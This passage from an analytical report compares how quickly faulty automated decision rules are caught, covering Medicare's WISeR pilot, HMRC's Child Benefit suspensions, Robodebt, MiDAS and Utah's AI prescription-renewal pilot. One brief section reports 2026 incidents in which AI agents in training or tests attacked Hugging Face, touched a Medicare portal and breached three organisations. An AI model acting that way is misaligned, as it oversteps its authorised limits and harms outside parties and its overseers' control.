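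The way the companies are paid makes the condition about intentions harder to meet. A company earns nothing for an approval, but for a refusal that stands it receives 25% of what Medicare would typically have spent, after a deduction for savings that earlier reviews achieved. If the typical cost is $10,000 and the deduction is 10%, the company earns $2,250. A poor quality score reduces this by at most 10%, to $2,025.

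CMS does have stronger penalties. A company loses its payment for a refusal that is overturned on resubmission or appeal, and CMS can withhold payments or end the contract if the company performs badly. But if nobody contests a wrong refusal, for example because the patient gives up, the company keeps its payment for that case unless CMS finds the error itself.

CMS promises in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* to audit regularly whether the companies' decisions match Medicare's coverage criteria, and it also scores how quickly they decide. Neither the guide nor the payment document gives the number of decisions CMS will audit, so outsiders can't estimate how soon CMS would notice that a company's software was wrongly refusing one kind of request.

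CMS is more specific about exempting providers from review. To qualify, a provider needs at least 10 requests in an assessment period and an approval rate of at least 90%. A provider whose requests meet the criteria 80% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least nine out of ten approved. Once a provider is exempt, the company may request records for at most 10 claims a year, though it can also use other checks that it discloses. If 10% of the provider's claims don't meet the criteria, the chance that those 10 records include none of them is 35%.

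Several companies had problems in the first months of the trial. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS and obtained internal records about the trial. According to Cohen's article for EFF, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (2026), the records show widespread delays and denials, and reports of patient harm. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. The New Jersey company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. CMS told the Washington company that its pattern of denials raised questions about whether it was following the guidance.

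The New Jersey company took full responsibility and said it had resolved most causes of the backlog. The Arizona company, which had sent no decision letters at all, said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed. However, an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two weeks.

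The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that the announcement of WISeR substantially affects the rights and obligations of providers and patients, though CMS stresses that WISeR leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged. Under prior review, every patient has to wait for a decision, including those whose requests are clearly justified.

HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports research comparing the six states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to their earlier level and the other services by 19.5%. Hannah Neprash, one of the two researchers, said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Independent doctors could find out by reviewing a random sample of refused requests, although this would miss patients whose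 doctors never requested authorization.

TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports another criticism, that busy clinicians will often defer to the AI, so their signature is too weak a safeguard.

### How well reviewers catch a machine's mistakes

Psychologists call this tendency *automation bias*. People accept a computer's suggestion and stop looking for evidence against it. EDPS describes several experiments with professionals.

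In the most recent study, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined how 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from an AI system and others did not. The researchers used two systems and designed only one of them to reduce bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reminder to be fair may therefore not be enough for a reviewer who knows that the company earns money from refusals.

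In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

Explaining the suggestion doesn't necessarily help. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described in short texts. The clinicians chose less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. But Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce overreliance, so the effect seems to depend on the task and the kind of explanation.

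These experiments make it hard to believe that a qualified reviewer will catch nearly every wrong decision. They don't show what share reviewers catch in daily work, where attention also fades because obvious failures are rare.

Agreement rates from real systems don't show it either. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. If the system was right 95% of the time, perfect reviewers would have agreed with it at the same rate. In the renewal service, where 1.5% of decisions are wrong during the laboratory fault, a perfect doctor would approve 98.5% of decisions and a doctor who never looked would approve 100%. The approval rate hardly distinguishes the two doctors, so a manager needs to know which cases the doctor stopped.

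### When approval becomes a formality

Critics of prior review say that reviewers who approve nearly everything add delay without detecting faults. The renewal service can test this claim with a fixed amount of a doctor's time. One working day allows 100 audits of five minutes each after renewals take effect, or 2,000 approvals of 15 seconds each beforehand.

If the doctor catches half of the wrong renewals in a 15-second review, only one takes effect on average before the first catch. If the doctor catches one in 20, 19 take effect, about the same as with a careful 5% audit, so even fairly careless approval can match the audit. If the doctor catches only one in 100, 99 take effect.

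Whether a doctor's review catches a fault depends on the fault. A screen that lists all of a patient's medicines may let the doctor spot lithium in seconds. The laboratory fault is much harder to see, because the doctor would have to open the earlier kidney results. A hurried doctor may also correct a wrong renewal without asking why it was wrong, so the service still wouldn't recognise the fault. Review also makes every patient wait until the doctor gets to their case.

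Supporters reply that this is an argument against bad review. They would give reviewers fewer cases and more time for each. EDPS also describes workflows in which a clinician records a judgement before seeing the software's answer, so the answer can't influence it. This takes longer, which is another reason to reserve it for dangerous decisions.

A second reviewer can also help. If two doctors each catch 70% of unsafe renewals and their misses are independent, together they catch 91%. Two doctors with the same training will probably miss some of the same cases, so the real figure would be lower. EDPS notes that reviewers who work in parallel, without knowing each other's verdict, are less open to bias than a second reviewer who checks the first one's decision.

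The service can also measure how attentive its reviewers are by planting test cases. Airport security does this with *Threat Image Projection*, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners at once whether they noticed. Suppose the service adds two invented unsafe renewals a day to the 20 real lithium cases. After a month, the doctors have seen 60 invented cases. If they caught 54, their estimated catch rate is 90%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The tests take about 10 minutes a day, and the software has to cancel any planted renewal that a doctor approves.

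A good score shows only that reviewers catch the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. Doctors who catch every invented lithium case may still miss a changed laboratory unit. The service can make the test more realistic by planting copies of errors found in its random audits, but the test will still leave out faults that nobody has seen.

### Weighing the detection window against the delay

To choose between prior review and later monitoring, an organisation can compare the harm a fault does before anyone recognises it with the harm of delaying correct decisions. Prior review is worthwhile if

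K × W × h × s > D

where K is the number of faults per year, W is the number of wrong decisions that would take effect during the detection window, h is the harm that remains from each one after the organisation has corrected it, and s is the share that reviewers would catch. D is the yearly cost of reviewing the decisions and making people wait. Reversibility enters through h, which is small if a late correction repairs most of the damage.

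We compare an office's decisions on heating grants with the renewal service's decisions for lithium patients. The detection window is 30 days in both cases, which is how long a 5% random audit needs for a 95% chance of catching an unsafe lithium renewal. We assume that a day's wait costs a grant applicant $1 and a lithium patient $5.

| | Heating grants | Renewals for lithium patients |
|---|---|---|
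| Decisions a day | 2,000 | 20 |
| Wrong because of the fault, per day | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong during 30 days | 300 | 60 |
| Harm left after correction, each | $50 | $20,000 |
| Harm from one fault | $15,000 | $1.2 million |
| Yearly cost of a two-day wait | $1.46 million | $73,000 |

A family that wrongly loses a grant can receive the money later, so most of the harm is temporary. Even with two faults a year, reviewing decisions before they take effect could prevent at most $30,000 of harm, and the delay alone would cost almost 50 times as much. The office should let the decisions take effect and monitor them afterwards.

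For the lithium patients, D is $146,000 a year: $73,000 for waiting and about the same for reviews at $10 each. If doctors catch 90% of the unsafe renewals, prior review prevents $1.08 million of harm per fault, which justifies the cost even if such a fault occurs only once in seven years. If they catch 10%, it prevents $120,000 per fault and breaks even only if such faults occur more than once a year.

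The calculation leaves out stray errors, which prior review also prevents. Counting them doesn't change the result for the grants, because even if reviewers stopped all 20 stray errors a day, they would save $1,000 a day, while the wait costs $4,000. For lithium patients, counting them strengthens the case for review.

However, this result depends heavily on what prior review is compared with. If doctors audited every lithium renewal on the day it took effect, they would see two unsafe cases within about a day, and the harm from one fault would fall from $1.2 million to about $40,000. The reviews would cost the same either way, so prior review would only have to prevent enough harm to offset the extra wait, which costs $73,000 a year. Ignoring stray errors, it would do so if there were about two such faults a year.

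If the pharmacy needs a few hours to prepare the tablets anyway, a doctor can spend 100 minutes reviewing the 20 lithium renewals during that time and stop the unsafe ones without delaying anyone's medicine.

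## How long faulty rules have run before anyone noticed

The renewal service's doctors would catch the laboratory fault within days or weeks because they are looking for faults. In the best-known public cases, faulty rules ran for months or years, and the people affected usually saw the problem before the organisation acted. HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions are the best documented of these cases, with official figures for how many enquiries HMRC opened each week and how many calls it took about them.

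### HMRC's pilot and its error rate

About 6.9 million UK families receive Child Benefit, and parents who move abroad usually lose the right to it. HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so it can keep paying for years after a move. In 2021 it began talking to the Home Office, which holds travel records. According to the National Audit Office, the Home Office warned that HMRC could use these records to start an enquiry but not to establish where someone lived. The records come mainly from information that airlines and other carriers submit before departure, so they include people who cancelled or missed their flight.

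In a pilot that ran from March to December 2024, HMRC gave the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff checked these people against the records of Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which UK employers deduct income tax, and dropped 527 who were evidently still working in the UK. Other checks removed 79 more. HMRC then suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

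Of those 3,656 claimants, 2,245 turned out to be ineligible and 1,411 eligible. If stopping an eligible family's payments counts as a wrong decision, the baseline error rate was 39%, even with the employment check in place. HMRC considered this a success because only about half of its other Child Benefit enquiries uncovered fraud or error. It estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments and that the full scheme would save £14 for every £1 spent.

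HMRC knew that some eligible families would temporarily lose payments, but expected this to cause them only a small administrative burden. It described the risk of wrongly flagging families as "remote" and "tolerable" in internal documents quoted in The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*.

### Three changes before the rollout

Staff agreed on two changes at a workshop in May 2025. They moved the employment check from the start of the process to the end. The experienced staff they had planned to use were not yet available, and the check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. They also wrote a longer letter for people who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area. The letter had 14 pages and 73 questions, and HMRC did not test it.

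HMRC did not plan the third change, which extended the Home Office's matching from absences in the previous 12 months to absences in the previous five years. HMRC discovered this only after the rollout had begun. The share of claimants who matched was about the same as in the pilot, so HMRC could not detect the change from that figure. With the longer period, the scheme could flag parents for an absence that ended before their child was born.

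Official accounts of the missing check differ. In a written answer to Parliament, *Child Benefit* (2025), the Treasury minister Tomlinson said that HMRC had "inadvertently omitted" it. This doesn't fit the National Audit Office's account of the workshop. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told the Treasury Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that staff had moved the check to streamline the process and had wrongly thought this would make no material difference.

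### Which steps were automated

Software compared the benefit records with the travel records and listed people who might have left the country. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it automated none of the decisions that followed. Its staff followed guidance to suspend payments by hand, and read the evidence that claimants sent before deciding whether they were eligible. The restored employment check later led to some payments being reinstated automatically. OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025) nevertheless classes the case as an AI incident because the system automatically flagged people.

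According to HMRC, a person carried out each suspension, so strictly speaking there was no handover. But those people had little information to judge by. The early checks that HMRC kept, such as whether the claimant had died or was a public servant posted abroad, removed only 5% of the Home Office's matches. The temporary staff no longer checked whether someone was still working in the UK, so in most cases a flag was enough to stop the payments.

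### August to October 2025

HMRC opened 200 to 400 enquiries a week from the beginning of August and greatly increased the number from mid-September. It suspended each family's payments when it sent the first letter. These are the National Audit Office's figures for selected weeks:

| Week beginning | New enquiries | Active enquiries | Calls handled | Calls per 100 active enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
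| 11 August | 312 | 871 | 85 | 10 |
| 8 September | 268 | 1,755 | 141 | 8 |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 5,252 | 403 | 8 |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13 |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 16,850 | 2,156 | 13 |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 21,769 | 2,798 | 13 |
| 27 October | 743 | 20,004 | 3,205 | 16 |

HMRC's performance measures covered the numbers of compliant and non-compliant claims and the losses prevented. HMRC did not directly measure how claimants fared or set a target for it. It counted calls, but had expected them to rise as the scheme grew. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not increase, but this was weak reassurance because the scheme affected only about one in 300 of the families receiving the benefit.

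Some families were also slow to realise anything was wrong. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted* describes a single mother in Yorkshire who received a letter saying she had moved to Spain. She had no passport and had never been to Spain, so she thought the letter was a scam and ignored it until her payment failed to arrive. HMRC reinstated her claim a week after she got in touch.

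In another written answer, *Child Benefit*, Tomlinson (2026) said HMRC became aware in mid-October that removing the employment check had wrongly drawn in some people. According to the National Audit Office's timeline, the problems became apparent through contact from claimants and members of Parliament. HMRC told ministers in late October. On 26 October, the press revealed that about 350 families in Northern Ireland had lost payments because of incomplete travel data. Two days later, O’Carroll and Butterly (2025), in *Families wrongly stripped of child benefit in HMRC fraud crackdown*, reported cases across the rest of the UK. HMRC restored the employment check on 29 October and stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month.

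The fault therefore went undetected for about ten or eleven weeks, and HMRC took roughly another two to stop the rollout. In those last two weeks, beginning 13 and 20 October, it opened 9,839 enquiries, about two-fifths of the total, and the second week was the busiest of the rollout. HMRC was still opening enquiries at an increasing rate after the date it says it knew of the problem, though this doesn't prove that publicity caused the stop.

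### What the look-back found

HMRC trained its new staff to carry out a simpler employment check and applied it to all open cases. As a result, it had reinstated 5,327 payments by mid-November. Other claimants could confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents, and had four more weeks to reply. HMRC apologised, backdated the payments and offered compensation to people who could show financial loss or distress. It had handled over 22,500 calls by February, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

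By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed 59% of the 23,794 suspended claims as eligible and 38% as ineligible, with 3% still open. The check that staff had left out at the start later cleared 5,327 people, or 38% of the eligible claimants. The other 8,829 would have lost their payments even if staff had done the check at the start, for example because they were self-employed and so not covered by PAYE.

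The share of wrong suspensions was hard to know earlier because eligible families usually replied first, and HMRC treated people who never replied as ineligible only after their deadlines had passed. In a letter to the Treasury Committee on 2 September, Marks (2026) reported that 19% of the cases closed by the end of October were ineligible. The figure fell to 8% in November and December, then rose to 27% in January and 41% in February, before settling at 39%. Anyone who judged the scheme on the November figure would have thought that more than nine in ten suspensions were wrong.

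HMRC also reported wrong figures. In January 2026 Marks told MPs that 17,048 claimants, or 71%, had proved eligible by the end of December, but in his September letter he put the number at that date at 12,800. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that HMRC corrected the number of people affected in Northern Ireland from 346 to around 800, and that an internal document had predicted that 64% of all the suspended claims would prove ineligible.

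### HMRC's defence and the relaunch

In his September letter, Marks accepted that HMRC had made errors when it first used the data and promised to carry out all the National Audit Office's recommendations. He also pointed out that the exercise had found around 9,300 ineligible claimants and protected about £60 million of public money. HMRC had argued earlier that checking travel data meant contacting fewer than 2% of claimants, while the alternative was to ask all of them to reconfirm their eligibility regularly.

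HMRC also doubts that the rollout was as much worse than the pilot as the figures suggest. It thinks the difference came from letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone, and the National Audit Office agrees that this probably made confirmation easier. Some of the 59% may therefore have been ineligible. But some of the people HMRC counted as ineligible because they never replied may have been entitled to the money. According to The Detail, around 14% of the cases HMRC first judged ineligible in the pilot were later overturned on appeal.

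The scheme restarted in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week, rising to 100 in the second half of April. A separate team checked the handling of every case. HMRC restored the employment check to the start of the process, added ferry and rail journeys to the data and excluded people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. It also shortened the forms and now gives claimants at least a month to reply before suspending payments.

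By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, and almost half of the closed cases involved ineligible claims. Marks thinks this shows that the scheme still finds many wrong claims, but this early figure could change considerably, as such figures did in the first rollout. HMRC now expects to save less than the £350 million forecast over five years, and is considering using a longer period of travel data to make up some of the difference.

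### What would have caught HMRC's fault sooner

A small random audit could have shown the effect of the missing check in the first week. If experienced staff had carried out the employment check on a random 5% of new enquiries, they would have looked at 11 of the 219 that HMRC opened that week. The check eventually cleared 22% of all the claimants. At that rate, the 11 would probably have included two or three people still working in the UK, and the chance of at least one would have been 94%. At the pilot's rate of 13%, the chance of at least one would have been 78%.

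But HMRC already knew from the pilot to expect such cases. An audit would have led HMRC to stop only if it had decided beforehand how many eligible families it was willing to suspend.

A checker would have worked on the first day, because the employment check tests every flag a second time. If HMRC had kept that check, more than 5,000 families would not have lost payments, though it would not have helped the 8,829 it could not clear.

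Statistical monitoring could have raised an alarm in early October. From mid-August until 21 September, HMRC handled about 6 calls a week for every 100 active enquiries. At that rate, it would have handled around 560 calls in the week beginning 29 September, but it handled 1,131. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, even allowing for people who called more than once. If HMRC had stopped at the end of that week, it would have opened about 14,600 fewer enquiries, or 60% of the total.

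The results of closed enquiries were a less reliable signal. About 240 enquiries had closed before HMRC scaled up in mid-September, far more than the 60 needed for a running test against the pilot. But the first enquiries to close mostly concern eligible families, so the test would have raised an alarm even if nothing had changed. A fair test would compare them with the first enquiries to close in the pilot.

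Grouping the pilot's results by region might have exposed the problem in Northern Ireland before the rollout. Many people there fly out of Belfast and return through Dublin, and the Home Office's data did not show them crossing the land border. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which may have been too few for the problem to show. But 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants in the rollout, or 90%, proved eligible. If the pilot's cases were similar, about 126 of the 140 would have been eligible, compared with 64 at the pilot's overall rate of 46%. A gap that large would be obvious even in a much smaller group. The gap may have been narrower in the pilot, which looked only at recent absences.

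Reviewing each case before suspension did not help, because the reviewers lacked the employment records. HMRC opened about 18,200 enquiries, three-quarters of the total, from 29 September onwards. If it had given a month's notice before suspending payments, those families would still have been receiving their money when it restored the check a month later.

### Robodebt: a legal warning before the start

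Australia's Robodebt scheme had a fault in the rule itself. It used *income averaging*, which takes a person's annual earnings from tax records and spreads them evenly over 26 fortnights. Income support depends on what someone earns in each fortnight, so averaging gives the wrong result for anyone whose earnings vary.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half of the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Her yearly income is A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. The software assigns A$1,000 of income to each fortnight in which she reported none, and calculates that she owes money.

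The scheme began in 2015, and from 2016 an online system took over most of the work. It prompted people to confirm or correct the tax figures, and if they didn't, it could calculate a debt by averaging, with little or no human involvement. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

According to the 2023 report of Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, lawyers in the department responsible for social security policy advised in December 2014, before the scheme issued its first debt, that income averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that later went to ministers did not mention averaging and stated that no change in the law was necessary. The people who made the decision never received the lawyers' advice.

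A second warning came in March 2017, when a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals decided that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Tribunal decisions at that level were unpublished and set no precedent, so officials could correct one person's debt and continue as before. The Royal Commission also found that the departments had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme that year.

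Australia's Robodebt scheme had run for more than four years when the government stopped raising debts by income averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. Refunds began in 2020. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

An audit of one in 1,000 cases could have quickly shown that the amounts were wrong. In a week with 20,000 cases, it would have covered 20 people, and payslips would have exposed the error for any of them with irregular work. The auditors would also have needed legal advice to learn that the whole method was unlawful. A check that used the same yearly figure would have produced the same debt. Prior review by staff did not prevent the error in 2015, because the staff applied averaging themselves. The jump in the number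 of cases was visible at once, but the government had planned for it and was counting on the savings.

### MiDAS: silence treated as guilt

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. It sometimes spread earnings evenly over a period, as Robodebt did, and so found differences that did not exist. When it found a difference, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without human involvement. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

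Many people never saw the questionnaire because it went to an old address or to an online account they had stopped using when they found work. The agency treated their silence as a sign of guilt, although it could just as well have meant that the letters weren't arriving.

Fraud findings rose sharply after Michigan launched MiDAS, and claimants who did learn they had been accused filed appeals. Both were warnings, but the agency had bought the system partly to find more fraud, so the rise looked like success, and each successful appeal settled only one claimant's case. In April 2015 a group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued. The agency ended fully automatic fraud findings that August, after about 22 months. Michigan's Auditor General published an audit of MiDAS in February 2016, when the automatic findings had already ended.

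The agency's own review, completed in 2017, covered 62,784 fraud findings. Of the 40,195 that the software had made alone, 85% were wrong. Even among the 22,589 in which staff had taken some part, 44% were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the figures don't show how many errors the staff prevented.

Almost any audit would have found this fault. The software made around 60 findings a day on its own. According to the formula for random audits, careful reviewers who checked only 1% of them would have found the first wrong one after two days on average. A daily count of questionnaires that nobody had opened or answered might have revealed the fault even sooner.

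### Laboratory incidents in 2026

Detection dates are also known for several incidents at AI companies in 2026, which involved actions by AI agents during training or tests. No organisation had handed over a class of decisions to those agents, so the incidents are relevant here only for how long detection took.

OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, nine days after the attack began and four days after the disclosure. OpenAI learned in August of a June incident that involved a Medicare portal, one to three months after it happened.

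Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The company must have recognised the breaches before disclosing them, so they went unnoticed for at most four months.

### Who noticed, and after how long

The last three rows of the table give dates only.

| Case | Onset | First available signal | Who recognised the fault | Stop | Number affected | Look-back |
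|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMRC | August 2025 | Pilot results, 2024 | HMRC, mid-October 2025, after contact from claimants and MPs | End of October 2025 | About 14,400 eligible claimants | 99% of enquiries complete by the end of March 2026 |
| Robodebt | 2015 | Legal advice, December 2014 | Government lawyers first, then a tribunal member in 2017 | November 2019 | About 433,000 people | Refunds from 2020 |
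| MiDAS | October 2013 | Rise in fraud findings after launch | Claimants and their lawyers, by April 2015 | August 2015 | About 34,000 wrong automatic findings | Review complete in 2017 |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Public disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI, 20 July | – | – | – |
| Medicare portal | June 2026 | – | OpenAI, August | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's tests | April 2026 | – | Anthropic, by 30 July | – | – | – |

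In the three government cases, outside pressure came before the rule was stopped. Yet HMRC and the Australian government had evidence of the problem before the first wrong decision, and Michigan's agency had it soon afterwards. Better detection alone would not have been enough, because nobody with the power to stop the rule treated the evidence as a reason to do so. Similarly, in the automatic benefit cancellations that the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, the department identified the problem and then took a long time to act.

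Companies have also relied on outsiders, as Anthropic did on user complaints about its routing error in 2025.

Reviewing past decisions can take longer than the fault lasted. Michigan's automatic findings ran for 22 months, and the review ended about two years after they stopped. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions faces a similar task with carer's allowance, though the error there was in official guidance, not software. According to WiredGov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, the department expects to take around two years to go through 200,000 cases and find the roughly 26,000 carers affected.

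### The faults that nobody hears about

These cases can't show how long a typical fault lasts or how often organisations find their own faults. An organisation that catches a faulty rule on its second day usually corrects it and has no reason to publish anything. A faulty rule that runs for years harms more people, so it is more likely to lead to a court case, an audit or a newspaper story.

The distortion can be large. Suppose organisations have 100 faults in a year. They find 90 themselves within a week, and one in 20 of these becomes public. Outsiders find the other 10 after about a year, and all of those become public. Outsiders then account for about 70% of the publicly known faults (10 of 14 or 15), although they found only 10% of all faults.

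Public and private records are also biased in the opposite direction, toward shorter delays. They omit the faults that nobody has found, which have the longest delays. Faults that wrongly approve people are especially likely to go unnoticed, because those people have little reason to complain.

An organisation can measure its own delays in noticing faults more fairly than outsiders can if it records the dates when each fault it finds began and was noticed, including faults it corrects the same day. It can also plant harmless faults at random times and measure how long its staff take to find them, although this has the same limits as planting test cases for reviewers.

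## When checking may be reduced, and when a person should take the decision back

The renewal service spends $1,000 a day on 100 audits. If several months pass without a serious error, its managers will ask whether 40 audits a day would be enough. Utah's government had to answer a similar question about a real prescription service and wrote down in advance how the checking would shrink.

### Utah's three phases of review

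Doctronic, a telehealth company, runs an AI system that renews existing prescriptions. Patients photograph their old label or bottle. The system compares the photo with a database of filled prescriptions and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start or change a treatment or supply controlled substances. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements and the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

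The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed in October 2025 despite its title, divides the pilot into three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision after it has taken effect.
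3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals once a month.

Press accounts differ from the agreement. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, and that the AI would then handle that class by itself. The agreement counts patients across all medicines, and it puts the second phase between these first reviews and the AI working by itself. Its drug list has nine classes, so the version in Becker's would have required 2,250 reviews before the AI handled all of them by itself.

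The agreement names several benchmarks for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no value the AI must reach. In a letter of April 2026, state officials said that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two begins, which leaves the decision to their judgement. They also said that doctors would review phase-two renewals soon after issue and that the phase-three sample would be random, but the agreement sets no deadline for those reviews and does not require a random sample.

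In phase three, an average of between 10 and 20 wrong renewals would occur by the time the random audit sampled one. With monthly review, some patients with a 30-day supply would have taken nearly all of their tablets before a doctor looked at the case.

The pilot has moved more slowly than one would expect from the numbers. It began in December 2025, and Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a doctor still had to approve every renewal the AI recommended. The 12-month agreement ended that month, but it allows one extension of up to a year. In early November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported that the state had kept the programme, with two fewer drugs on its list.

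### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results Utah published for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and in the other 9% they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They also thought 31% of the cases the AI had passed on didn't need a doctor, which the state welcomed as appropriate caution in a new system.

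If second reviewers looked only at the disagreements, the 91% agreement rate could rise but not fall. Suppose the first doctor agrees with 91 of 100 recommended renewals and questions nine. A second doctor reviews those nine and sides with the AI on six, which raises the rate to 97%. Nobody rechecks the other 91, so none of them can become disagreements. If the second doctor had also reviewed those and questioned 6% of them, five or six would have become disagreements, and the final rate would have been about 91% again.

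A fair second review would include a random sample of the cases where the first reviewers agreed with the system. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that Doctronic's own physicians made those first judgments, although the state has started an independent review.

The disagreements seem to have been mild. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in every disagreement as "minor-to-moderate" or lower. But where the disagreement was over a missing laboratory result, the doctor couldn't tell whether the renewal was safe, and a later blood test might show that some of those patients should have stopped the medicine.

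### The licensing board's objection

In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Board argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, because the dose may need adjusting or a new medicine may interact with the old one. Without reassessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Board learned of the agreement only after the state had signed it.

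The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every refill, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, that Doctronic reported every month and that the state could change or cancel it if it missed safety benchmarks.

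This is a good answer for phase one, in which doctors still make the final decision, but it doesn't settle the Board's objection to the later phases, when patients will receive medicines before a doctor reassesses them, or without a doctor reassessing them at all.

In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) partly addressed the critics' concerns. It proposed removing flecainide, a medicine for irregular heartbeat, from the list. For three medicines that prevent blood clots, it proposed that the AI ask about bleeding before every refill and that patients see a doctor after about 90 days and have their kidneys checked. Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure tablet, would need a recent blood test. Although the state wanted closer checks on some medicines, the agreement still counted all patients together.

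### What a clean run proves

If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean run at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this shortcut the *rule of three*. A clean run of n cases therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3/n.

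| Cases without an error | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If doctors found no errors among Doctronic's first 250 patients, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If they found none among the next 1,000, it could still be as high as 0.3%, or 60 wrong renewals in every 20,000.

The figure for dangerous errors is weaker, because an unsafe renewal can occur only when the AI recommends one. At a 72% recommendation rate, 250 requests produce about 180 recommendations. Even if reviewers found no errors in those 180, the true error rate could be as high as 1.7%. But reviewers questioned 9% of Doctronic's recommended renewals, or about 16 in 180. If a third of those were wrong, there would be about five errors, and the true rate could be almost 6%.

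The agreement's list contains 192 drugs, so 250 patients is an average of about 1.3 per drug. If patients asked for all drugs equally often, about 52 of the 192 would not come up. By the end of phase two there would be an average of six or seven cases per drug. Even if the AI got six out of six right for a drug, it could still be getting more than a third of that drug's renewals wrong overall. In practice, common medicines would have many more cases and rare ones fewer.

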